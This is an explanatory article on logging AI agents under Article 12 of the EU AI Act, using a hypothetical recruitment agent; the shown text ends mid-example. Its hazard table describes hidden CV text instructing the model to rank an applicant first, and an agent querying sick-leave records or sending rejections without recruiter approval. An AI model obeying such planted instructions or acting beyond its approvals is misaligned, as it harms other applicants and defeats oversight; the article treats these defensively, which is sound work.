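# Automatic logging of AI agents under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, with alert thresholds and escalation

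## What Article 12 requires and when it covers an AI agent

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 12 ("Record-keeping") requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. From 2 December 2027, this requirement will cover software that, for example, ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Some of this software is now built as AI agents, which pursue a goal over several steps by calling tools, such as databases, e-mail or code, with little human direction. Article 12 does not specify when a recorded event should trigger an alert or who should then step in. Companies have to work out both themselves from the Act's other duties and from draft technical standards.

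Article 12 applies only to high-risk AI systems, the second-highest of the four risk levels on the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, including social scoring. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems if they meet a set of requirements, one of which is Article 12. The two lower levels are limited risk and minimal or no risk.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts or medical devices, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Under Article 6(2), its intended purpose matches one of the uses listed in Annex III, which span eight areas, from biometrics and employment to courts and elections. If an agent that does office work is high-risk, it will almost always be under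 Annex III.

Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. According to the definitions that accompany artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. One company can be both, since "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. For example, a bank that builds an agent in-house and runs it on its own loan applicants is both provider and deployer.

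Engineers use "deployer" more loosely than the Act does. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat the "operator or deployer" as a single layer, the organisation that selects the model and tools, sets the policies and issues the credentials. A company that does all this may well be a provider under the Act. In the paper's description of how an agent works, the model receives descriptions of the available tools and emits a structured call, the host software executes the call, and the result goes back to the model, where it may shape the next step. Several rounds of planning, document retrieval and delegation to sub-agents can therefore come between a person's request and the action that finally affects someone.

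In a hypothetical case, a software company sells an agent that screens job applicants, and an employer uses it. The agent opens each application in a mailbox, extracts the CV, checks professional licences against a public register, scores the applicant against the job description, sends a shortlist to a recruiter and e-mails interview slots to the shortlisted applicants. The software company is the provider, and the employer is the deployer.

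### The text of Article 12

Article 12 has three paragraphs. The first requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The provider must therefore build a system that can log, while other articles cover the duty to keep the logs. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, "automatic" rules out notes that staff write by hand, and "lifetime" runs from deployment to decommissioning, including every release in between. The Act does not define an event. In logging practice, the term covers any change of state or circumstances that a system can log, including an expected change that fails to happen, such as a recruiter's approval that never arrives.

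Paragraph 2 ties the logs to a purpose. They must provide traceability, the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, at a level "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". To that end the system must be able to record events that are relevant for three things:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights (the sense of Article 79(1)), or in which it may undergo a substantial modification;
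- post-market monitoring, which is the provider's own tracking of how the system performs once customers have it;
- monitoring of the system's operation by the deployer.

A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The employer could well make such a change by connecting the recruitment agent to a tool that searches applicants' social media, and a useful log would show when the tool first ran.

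No list of events follows the word "relevant", so the provider works out which events matter from the risks it knows about. A risk it has overlooked may therefore leave no record in the log.

Paragraph 3 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database without the active involvement of the people concerned. Such a system must log the start and end of each use, the reference database checked, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. This minimum does not apply to the recruitment agent. In principle, its provider could leave out start and end times and still comply if the logs served the purposes in paragraph 2, although it is hard to see how they would without those times.

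Article 12 does not mention alerts or numerical thresholds, prescribe a format, or require tamper-proof storage. The Help Net Security article, whose writer is building a product that signs agent logs, concedes that tamper-proof storage is not required but argues that a log someone can silently alter has no value as evidence. That may be good engineering advice, but as the text stands, a provider does not breach Article 12 merely by keeping an ordinary, editable log.

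Article 12 does not mention agents. Until July 2026, neither did the rest of the Act, and many guides still describe it that way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that month and added a single mention, in a new Annex XIV. The annex gives codes for the kinds of system that outside assessment bodies are competent to assess. One code, for emerging technologies, includes "Agentic AI", but this creates no logging duty.

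Article 12, as Parliament and Council adopted it in 2024, does not require logging to conform to recognised standards. The Commission's 2021 proposal did, and people still mistakenly attribute the requirement to Article 12. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal under the Act, is presumed to conform with the law, but providers may also prove compliance by other means. For logging, only draft standards exist so far.

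### What the neighbouring articles add

The parts that Article 12 lacks lie elsewhere in the Act, spread over several articles and split between provider and deployer.

| What Article 12 lacks | Where the Act supplies it | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| A basis for choosing which events to record | Article 9: risk management throughout the system's life | Provider |
| People able to intervene or stop the system | Article 14: human oversight | Provider designs for it, deployer assigns the people |
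| A period for keeping the logs | Articles 19 and 26(6): at least six months | Provider and deployer |
| Someone who watches the system in use | Article 26(5): monitoring of operation | Deployer |
| Analysis of performance after sale | Article 72: post-market monitoring | Provider |
| A report to an authority | Article 73: notification of serious incidents, those that lead to the harms in Article 3(49) | Provider |

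Article 13 requires the provider to explain to deployers how to collect and interpret the logs. None of these articles sets a numerical alert threshold. The Commission may provide more detail. It must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and the European Union's amendment requires it to issue guidance with a template for post-market monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

A provider that breaches Article 12 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Help Net Security. Article 99 does not list Article 12 by number, but Article 99(4) applies the 3% limit to breaches of Article 16, which requires providers to make their high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements, including Article 12. The 7% figure sometimes cited comes from Article 99(3), which covers only prohibited practices.

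For a large company, the ceiling is the higher of the two amounts. For small and medium-sized enterprises, Article 99(6) sets it at the lower amount, and the European Union's amendment now does the same for "small mid-caps", the size class just above. A mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million faces a ceiling of €3 million instead of €15 million. Help Net Security wrongly applies the higher amount to every company. The amendment also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, exclusive charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For these systems, Article 12 breaches stay in the 3% band, but if a company ignores the AI Office's orders, the office can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover per day.

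### When an agent is high-risk

Whether these requirements bind a particular agent depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider has in mind, as shown in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The most detailed interpretation of this test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. The draft is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that the final version is planned for the end of 2026 and predicts that the draft's general approach will shape how national authorities interpret Article 6 from 2027.

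The recruitment agent is clearly high-risk. Annex III, point 4(a), lists the analysis and filtering of job applications and the evaluation of candidates. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters, who remain free to override it. The Commission treats the tool as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. Human involvement has "no effect on the classification" under Article 6(2), because it does not change what the system is for, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

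The provider might look for a way out in Article 6(3). That provision exempts an Annex III system that meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
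- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Meeting one condition is enough for an exemption, but the European Commission wants all four read narrowly because of the general rule that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome. In its recruitment examples, a system can be exempt if it checks licences against an official register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", schedules interviews, or organises the information in CVs into a searchable database. A system that produces suitability scores cannot be exempt.

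Three of the recruitment agent's steps look just like the exempt examples, but under the draft a provider cannot exempt everything except the scoring by selling the steps as separate modules. The Commission treats components that jointly influence an individual decision as one system, and gives agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions as an example. If the whole chain is the high-risk system, Article 12 covers the licence check as well as the score. That seems right, since a false "not confirmed" could rule out an applicant as surely as a low score.

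The draft is less consistent about agents whose steps are all harmless. In one paragraph, the European Commission treats linked actions as high-risk only where they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. In another, it denies the exemption to any system that forms part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without that condition. Taken literally, the second paragraph would make an interview scheduler high-risk merely because it belongs to an agent. The narrower reading is more plausible because the draft also keeps the exemption for procedural functions that are genuinely separable from the high-risk system. The final version should settle the point.

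The recruitment agent is high-risk whichever condition of Article 6(3) it meets, because it profiles people, and an Annex III system that profiles natural persons is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal aspects, such as performance at work, reliability or economic situation. Predicting who will do a job well therefore counts as profiling, though sorting people by age or height may not. Many agents that deal with individuals will not qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption for this reason. Help Net Security adds that it is hard to argue "no material influence" for any agent that calls tools and acts on the results by itself.

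A provider that claims the exemption does not have to keep Article 12 logs, but it must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. The EU's amendment shortened the registration form but kept both duties. Authorities can reopen the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

Article 12 may not cover a general coding agent. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes coding agents that create pull requests, select software dependencies, interpret test failures and change infrastructure. Annex III lists none of these uses, and in the European Commission's reading, a system whose intended purpose includes no Annex III use cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2). An agent that can take down a company's servers may therefore have no logging requirement under Article 12, even though a CV ranker with read-only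 access must log events throughout its lifetime.

Even so, the programs that run coding agents already record prompts, replies and tool calls in full, according to Kainan and Hershman of the software company JFrog. The classification can change with the product. If the vendor added a feature that rated the developers whose code the agent reviews, the agent would come within Annex III, point 4(b), which covers monitoring and evaluating workers' performance.

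A general-purpose agent that a customer uses for credit scoring is a harder case than either. Suppose a bank subscribes to an office agent and has it read the income and payment records of mortgage applicants and score each one. Annex III, point 5(b), covers systems for evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishing their credit score, and the score may be a number, a ranking or a label. It excludes systems that assess only companies and systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud. The bank's use fits neither exclusion, and it is also profiling because it evaluates people's economic situation. The use is therefore high-risk, which leaves the question of who counts as the provider.

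If the vendor's instructions, terms and sales material present the agent as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The vendor would then be the provider of a high-risk system even before any bank signed up. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes it. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, observes that many general-purpose providers explicitly mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing, and warns that the standard for excluding such uses may be high.

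If the vendor did exclude credit scoring, clearly and everywhere, the bank becomes the provider under Article 25(1). A deployer takes on that role if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. The bank has changed the purpose, so it must comply with Article 12 and ensure that an agent it did not build can record the relevant events.

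It is unclear how much help the bank can demand from the original vendor. Under Article 25(2), as worded in the European Union's amendment, the vendor must normally supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. But that duty does not apply if the vendor clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one, as this vendor did. The bank may therefore have to log the agent from the outside, at the databases and tools the bank controls. Article 25(4) might help the bank. It requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of whatever the provider integrates, and it has no equivalent exception for a vendor that forbade the use.

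The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will have to explain how the two paragraphs fit together. The guidelines might also cover the more ordinary case of an individual loan officer who pastes an applicant's bank statements into a chat window and asks for an opinion. It is far from obvious that doing this changes the AI system's intended purpose.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

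The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk systems under Annex III, and 2 August 2027 for those under Annex I. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 but did not change the wording of Article 12. Guides from before summer 2026, including Help Net Security's, still give the August 2026 deadline. For some Annex I products, the Commission can also limit Articles 9 to 15, including the logging duty in Article 12, where sectoral law already protects people at least as well.

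Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. According to the European Union's explanatory recital, if one unit was on the market before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A company that launched the recruitment agent in November 2027 and left its design alone would not need Article 12 logging for it in 2028, or even in 2035. But vendors often replace the model inside an agent, and it is unclear whether that counts as a significant design change, which would end the exemption. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by a fixed date, 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

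The European Union's legislators justified the delay by pointing to late standards and to national authorities that did not yet exist. This justification had some merit. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), the head of TIC Council, which represents the companies that assess conformity, said that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for designating authorities, and that without them "the system cannot fully function". The consumer organisation BEUC objected in the same report that the proposal amounted to deregulation that would benefit Big Tech almost exclusively. The delay does leave the people whom these systems assess with less protection, since an applicant whom an agent rejects in early 2027 has no guarantee under Article 12 that a log of the decision exists.

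In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticizes the delay on different grounds. She argues that the Act's difficulties lie in its design, and that a provider with no standard to follow today may still have none when the new date arrives. (She counts seventeen months of extra time for Annex III systems, but it is sixteen.) Her point applies especially to Article 12, which states the purposes of logging but leaves the content of the log to be worked out. The extra time helps a provider only if it brings standards or guidance the provider can build to. The European Union's legislators called on the Commission to have these ready in due time, but they made the new dates unconditional, so the duty to log begins whether or not the standards are finished.

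## Deriving the events to record from the risk assessment

A provider that must log events relevant to risk first needs a list of the risks, which Article 9 of the AI Act requires it to draw up. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) breaks the article into steps: the provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluates them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and takes measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. It repeats these steps throughout the system's life and adds risks discovered after sale.

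The researchers, from two universities in Pisa and the Scuola Normale Superiore, worked with the compliance and software teams of an Italian bank. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for providers of recruitment software. They leave empirical evaluation to later work, so the questions are a good guide to what a provider should consider but are not evidence of what works. One of the Article 12 questions, which directly concerns the link to Article 9, is which outputs or patterns the provider treats as signs that the system may present a risk.

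Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, while Article 12 has no such limit. For example, a provider may be unable to stop an employer from using a ranking to justify a choice it has already made. The provider could leave that risk out of the Article 9 file, even though the log should help to identify it.

### From hazard to log field

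Five steps lead from the risk assessment to an entry in the log. The licence check in the recruitment agent gives a small example:

1. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Suppose the agent treats a licence register that fails to answer as proof that the applicant has no licence.
2. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard. Here, a qualified nurse applies while the register is offline.
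3. An observable event is a change that software can detect and that accompanies the hazardous situation. The register lookup times out.
4. A recording criterion is the rule that decides whether an event goes into the log, such as "record every licence lookup, including those that end without an answer".
5. A log field is a named place in a log entry for one piece of information. This entry needs one field for the register's response and another for the agent's conclusion.

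The last step is easy to get wrong. If the log records only "not confirmed", an outage looks the same as a missing licence, and nobody can later find the nurses whom the agent wrongly turned down.

prEN 18228, the draft European standard on AI risk management, takes its definitions of hazard and hazardous situation from product safety but changes the definition of harm, as the free preview in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* shows. Under the draft, harm includes any interference with fundamental rights, even if the person loses nothing and never notices. Rejected applicants seldom learn how software ranked them, so a provider that waits for complaints will miss much of the harm.

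The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, such as a limit on bias in a ranking. The preview ends partway through the definitions, so it does not include the clause on identifying hazards or an annex with examples.

A provider can also check an existing log by working through the five steps backwards. This shows which hazards the log would miss. It also identifies fields that neither help detect a hazard nor serve another purpose in Article 12, and that may therefore store applicants' personal data unnecessarily.

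### What the two logging drafts require

Two other drafts would require this kind of derivation, although neither lists the five steps. One is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging designed for use with a risk management system. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* contains the first part of the November 2025 draft. The draft calls risk the "primary driver" for monitoring and controlling AI systems, and requires organisations to consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which events are relevant, and which relevant events to log.

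Each decision can go wrong separately. Suppose the recruitment agent queries a staff database. If the provider monitors the e-mail tool but not the database connection, it cannot detect the query. If it monitors the connection but treats all reading as harmless, it will dismiss the query as irrelevant. If it treats queries as relevant but logs only one in a hundred to save storage, it will probably not record this one.

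The draft also requires the provider to document and justify its criteria for relevance and, separately, its criteria for logging, as well as any limits it accepts because of privacy, memory or processing power. The provider must specify what the system does when the log's memory overflows. If a provider logged only one query in a hundred because storage was expensive, an auditor could then find that reason and its justification in the file.

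Clause 7 groups the triggers for logging into three categories:

- Operation includes software errors, unusual inputs, potential attacks, and user requests with their outcomes.
- Automated monitoring includes unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, and model drift, a gradual change in how the model performs.
- Human oversight covers interventions by users or operators, according to the summary in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrotechnical association.

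The preview stops in Clause 6, so only the headings of Clause 7 are public, and none of them mentions tool calls. But the draft lists communication between the system and its components, and the use of stored or external data, as possible sources of log information. These cover an agent's database queries well enough.

The European draft, prEN 18229-1 of May 2026, follows the AI Act more closely. Its opening pages are public in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*. The draft's definition of traceability requires logs to contain enough information for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

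Providers can test whether a log meets this definition, but the definition is narrow. A log could meet it and still not show why an applicant was ranked fortieth. An employer that owes her an explanation under Article 86 may need more than the definition requires.

prEN 18229-1 then requires the provider to choose a level of traceability that suits the intended purpose. The provider also checks the features of its hazardous situations against Table 1, which attaches extra logging duties to them. The first row concerns irreversible harm. If any hazardous situation could cause it, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The preview breaks off in the middle of this row.

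Even that row requires some judgement for the recruitment agent. An employer can reopen a wrongly rejected application, but usually not once somebody else has the job, so a cautious provider would treat the harm as irreversible.

The contents pages of prEN 18229-1 group the events to log by the purposes in Article 12, with two groups for hazardous situations. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a contents list for the same draft from the German standards institute DIN, also lists a summary table of events to log, but the table itself is not public.

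Publicly available examples of events come largely from machinery and computer operations, such as temperature readings, a device switching off, or processor load. The provider of an agent will have to identify the equivalent events for its system. For example, a new permission on a database account is a change of state, just like a device switching off, but few people would think of it after reading those examples.

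The drafts depend on one another. prEN 18229-1 lists prEN 18228 and ISO/IEC 24970 as normative references, so some or all of their content is part of its requirements. prEN 18228 lists prEN 18229-1 in the same way, but under a longer title that includes transparency and human oversight. The May draft no longer has that title, so the texts evidently need another round of editing.

### The status of the drafts and the presumption of conformity

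None of the three drafts is a harmonised standard yet. In May 2026, prEN 18228 and prEN 18229-1 entered the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on the text. iTeh Standards lists publication dates of 30 May 2027 for the logging draft and 30 March 2027 for the risk management draft. ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. It had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). StandICT.eu's directory of standards work also lists it as a final draft, in the entry *Artificial intelligence*. Its public text is from the previous stage, so details may have changed.

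A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the Act before submitting it for citation. In its standardisation request, the Commission notes that the presumption extends to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 "covered by those standards or parts thereof". A standard on logging would therefore not help a provider show that its human oversight is adequate.

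If there were a harmonised standard, a provider could show that it had followed the standard instead of having to argue that its way of choosing events satisfies Article 12. The system would then be presumed to comply, and an authority that disagreed would have to explain why it still fell short. This presumption would probably protect the provider's method better than its list of events, because prEN 18229-1 bases the list on the hazardous situations the provider identifies. A provider that overlooked an obvious hazard could hardly claim to have applied the standard properly.

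Following ISO/IEC 24970 alone would not be enough either. According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical content, and the European standard adds the annex that maps this content to the Act and so creates the presumption of conformity.

*EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, announced the publication of a standard on quality management systems on 30 July. The standard became applicable as a harmonised standard about eleven weeks later, on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. If prEN 18229-1 is published on 30 May 2027 and the Commission is equally quick, providers will have the presumption of conformity for logging in mid-August, less than four months before the duty to log begins on 2 December. That leaves little time to rebuild a logging system, so most providers will have to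 start from the drafts.

The first edition may also have known faults. CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced an exceptional procedure that lets a draft AI standard skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version.

### Four hazards of the recruitment agent

Suppose the employer uses a fuller version of the recruitment agent. It reads applications, queries the employer's database of staff and former applicants, ranks all the candidates, and e-mails rejections once a recruiter approves them. The table applies the five steps to four of the agent's hazards.

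| Hazard | Hazardous situation | Observable event | Recording criterion | Main log fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased ranking: the model marks applicants down for career gaps, which are more common among women | A recruiter relies on a ranking that includes applicants with career gaps | The agent assigns a score; a scheduled bias test produces a result | Every score, including those of rejected applicants; every test result, good or bad | Applicant code, job, score, rank, model version, test result |
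| Access to data the agent should not see: its database account can open sick-leave records | A current employee applies for another post | The agent queries a table outside the approved list, with or without success | Every query, including refused ones | Account, table and columns, number of records, application in progress, allowed or refused |
| Rejections without review: the e-mail tool works without an approval | The agent has rejections ready that no recruiter has checked | The agent sends a rejection although the expected approval never arrived | Every attempt to send a rejection, with its approval or the lack of one | Recruiter, time of approval, time of sending, number of rejections in the batch |
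| Hostile instructions in a CV: hidden text tells the model to put this applicant first | The agent reads the CV while ranking other applicants | A scanner finds hidden text; the agent makes an unusual tool call after reading the CV | Every document read, scanner result and tool call | File fingerprint, scanner result and version, subsequent tool calls |

Selective logging does the most damage when the hazard is biased ranking. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 400 of them with a career gap, and the agent shortlists 20 people with a gap and 60 without. The selection rates are 20/400 = 5% and 60/600 = 10%, so applicants without a gap are twice as likely to be shortlisted. No single log entry shows this difference. If the provider had logged only the 80 shortlisted applicants, it would know the 20 and the 60 but not the 400 and the 600, and could not calculate either rate. Punzi and colleagues ask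 providers whether they log every borderline decision or only unusual spikes in the totals. To measure bias, the provider needs to log the clear rejections as well.

It also requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. A CV shows career gaps, but it usually doesn't state ethnicity or disability, and storing such data in the log would create a new hazard. One way around this is to run the agent on invented CVs that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name, and to log the results. Punzi and colleagues list tests with simulated applicant profiles among the evidence a provider could document.

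The database hazard differs in that the harm is complete as soon as an unauthorised query succeeds, because prEN 18228 treats unauthorised access to personal information as an interference with privacy even if nothing further happens. A log of that query can only serve as evidence of the harm. Refused queries give an earlier warning, so the log needs to include them as well as successful reads. The log fields contain column names rather than the columns' contents, because otherwise the log would become a copy of the sick-leave records.

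Software can detect that a rejection was never approved only if the provider has defined when the approval should arrive. A recruiter may also approve rejections without reviewing them, for example by approving 300 within 40 seconds of opening the list. The approval time and batch size reveal this, although the provider should also record when the recruiter opened the list.

The two European drafts differ slightly on how to classify hidden instructions. prEN 18228 notes that cyber threats can be hazards, while prEN 18229-1 counts threats to the system as hazards only if they are themselves a source of harm. The hidden text could therefore be classed as the hazard or merely as the cause of an unfair ranking. The log is the same either way, as long as the risk assessment covers the case somewhere. The people harmed are the other applicants, one of whom may lose an interview.

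The criterion covers every document, not only suspicious ones, because a scanner will miss some tricks. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if the file changes. If someone discovers a new trick in June, the provider can check the applications the employer still holds from March and use the fingerprints to find what the agent did after reading each suspicious file.

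ISO/IEC 24970 classifies scores and queries as triggers from operation, the bias test and the scanner as automated monitoring, and the approval as human oversight. Most of these entries will never need anyone's attention, and setting the alert threshold is a separate decision from choosing what to record.

### Changes to the agent after release

A risk assessment describes a particular version of a system, and agents change often. Article 12 therefore also covers events that help to identify a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The heading in prEN 18229-1 refers to "potential" substantial modifications, which is sensible because software can record a change but people must judge what it means in law.

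The model is the most obvious part that can change. Punzi and colleagues give replacing the underlying language model with a new version as an example of a potentially substantial modification. Many agents call a model on another company's servers, and that company may update it without changing the name. The provider should log the exact version identifier if the server returns one. It could also run the same fifty test applications through the agent every day. A language model's output varies a little from run to run, but a marked shift in the ranking of the fifty would show that something had changed, even if the identifier had not.

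Providers can describe planned model updates in the technical documentation as pre-determined changes under Annex IV, and these do not count as substantial modifications. For a planned update, the log should show that the promised accuracy and bias tests ran on the new version and what the results were.

The employer might connect the agent to its contract system so that it can send job offers. If the provider assessed the risks of an agent that only ranks and rejects applicants, that assessment no longer covers everything the agent can do. The agent could record its available tools at the start of every session, so that the log would show the new tool before the agent first used it.

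Permissions are harder to track because they can change without any change to the agent. An administrator at the employer might give the agent's account access to the whole staff database, perhaps to fix an error message. The provider's software would record nothing unusual until the agent ran a query that it could not have run before. It is unclear whether the law would treat a setting in the employer's database as a change to the AI system, but the hazard is the same either way, so the agent should record its effective permissions.

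The system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every session, is the easiest part to change. Correcting a spelling mistake in it has no legal significance, but one added sentence could make the agent reject anyone who scores below 40 without waiting for a recruiter, which would undermine the human oversight Article 14 requires. A fingerprint of the prompt shows only that the text has changed. Someone has to compare the two versions to judge the change, so the provider must keep both.

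For any such change, Punzi and colleagues suggest recording the old and new versions, the time of activation, the reason, the person who initiated it and the components it affects. Recording who initiated the change matters because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

Small changes can also add up. Thirty edits to a system prompt may together produce an agent that nobody has assessed, even if each looks trivial compared with the previous version. prEN 18229-1 defines traceability relative to the version placed on the market. A provider that compares each new prompt with that version will notice the accumulated difference.

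### How monitoring after sale changes the list of events

The post-market monitoring required by Article 72 can reveal new risks, which may require logging new events. Of the two European drafts, prEN 18228 has a clause on collecting, reviewing and acting on information after sale, and prEN 18229-1 has a subclause on the "continual reassessment of events to log".

Suppose three rejected nurses complain to the employer, which passes the complaints on to the provider. The provider finds in the log that the licence check returned "not confirmed" for all three, although the register was online. The nurses had changed their surnames on marriage, but the register still listed them under their old ones. This hazard was missing from the provider's risk assessment. The observable event is a lookup in which the licence number matches but the surname does not, so the log needs a field for the type of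 mismatch. More importantly, the provider should repair the check so that it no longer fails nurses who have changed their surnames.

Earlier entries do not contain the new field, so to find other applicants the fault affected, the provider would have to repeat the old lookups. It can do this only if it or the employer still has the licence numbers. A log that records a little more than the known hazards require makes such searches easier.

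The cycle depends on information that the employer often receives first. Punzi and colleagues ask whether the logging system tracks information from deployers, such as candidates' appeals, and which conditions trigger a new round of risk assessment. The provider should set those conditions in advance. A reasonable rule might be to hold a review every quarter and after any new model, new tool or confirmed group of similar complaints.

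They also ask whether the log shows that planned monitoring took place. If a daily check of the scores stopped running in March, the provider should record each missing result as an event. Otherwise, a log with no entries about the scores could mean either that they were fine or that nobody had checked them.

### Agents whose behaviour no one can foresee

This approach assumes that the provider can foresee the hazards, which may not be possible with an agent that plans its own steps. The introduction to ISO/IEC 24970 says that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", and that the relevance of events can shift with users' needs, operating conditions or interactions with other AI systems. prEN 18229-1 also notes that a system may present risks that the provider did not identify before release. A log based only on foreseen hazards would therefore be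 hard to defend.

The objection is weaker for an agent with a few specific tools. The recruitment agent may combine its steps in ways nobody expected, but it can affect applicants only by reading documents, querying databases, producing scores and sending messages. The provider can record all of these actions, together with every change to the model, tools, permissions and system prompt, without knowing in advance which will matter. If the agent e-mails applicants to ask for their bank details, the log will contain the e-mail even though the risk assessment did not anticipate it.

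Recording everything would not replace the derivation, because some of the necessary events do not occur unless the provider arranges for them. The agent does not by itself produce a bias test result, or an entry for an approval that never came. The provider adds these because the risk assessment shows a need for them. Logging can also slow a system down and increase its footprint, as ISO/IEC 24970 acknowledges, and full copies of every CV and e-mail would put a great deal of personal data in one place.

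The amount of detail can also vary. ISO/IEC 24970 gives the example of logging at a higher frequency during a cyberattack. But if the system starts recording full detail only when software detects the attack, the log will miss the steps that led up to it. A provider can avoid this by always recording full detail and deleting it after a few days unless a check finds a problem. This helps with problems that surface quickly, such as a sudden run of odd database queries, but not with bias that takes months to show.

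For a general office agent with a web browser and the ability to run code, the objection is much harder to answer. One call to "run code" may contain a thousand actions, including reading files and contacting outside servers, but a provider that records only tool calls would see a single entry. To see the rest, it must also log the files, processes and network connections that the code uses, and then work out which of these events affected a particular person.

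## Recording an agent's actions so that a decision can be reconstructed

Once a provider has chosen which events to record, it must decide what each log entry contains, which software writes it and how the entries link together. A rejected applicant may question the decision months later, when the agent's session has ended and nobody can ask the agent about it as they could ask a recruiter.

### What one step leaves in the log

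Suppose the recruitment agent is about to reject applicant 2217, who applied for nursing job 118. A complete record of this step has eight parts:

- the instruction: the recruiter's request and the system prompt in force;
- the context the agent retrieved: the CV, the job description and the licence register's answer, with the time of the lookup, since the register may answer differently next week;
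- the model: both the version the agent requested and the version that actually replied;
- the proposed tool call with its parameters, such as "send rejection template 4 to applicant 2217";
- the authorisation result: whether the software allowed the call, and under which rule;
- the tool's response, here the mail server's acceptance and a message number;
- the effect in the world: the e-mail arrives or bounces, and the employer's database lists the application as closed;
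- the human approval: which recruiter gave it, when she opened the list, when she approved it and what the screen showed her.

These should be kept separate because a refused call has a proposal but no effect, and a mail server can accept a message that never arrives. Solozobov (2026) observes in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that many logs hold enough to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether it was appropriate. For applicant 2217, the CV, prompt and model version might be enough to replay the decision, but judging it also requires the approval and the rule that allowed the e-mail to go out.

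The timing of records also matters. The log format proposed in *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) calls for two records whenever a high-risk system changes something outside itself, one before the action with the authorisation decision and one after it with the result. A record written only afterwards cannot show that any check came before the action. The pair also exposes crashes, because a first record without a second means that the agent started an action and may not have finished it.

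A shortened entry for the sent rejection could look like this:

```
{
  "record_id": "r-0412",
  "timestamp": "2028-03-14T10:42:07Z",
  "agent_id": "recruitment-agent",
  "agent_version": "3.2.0",
  "model_id": "example-model-2028-02-10",
  "session_id": "s-77",
  "parent_record_id": "r-0411",
  "recording_component": "tool-gateway",
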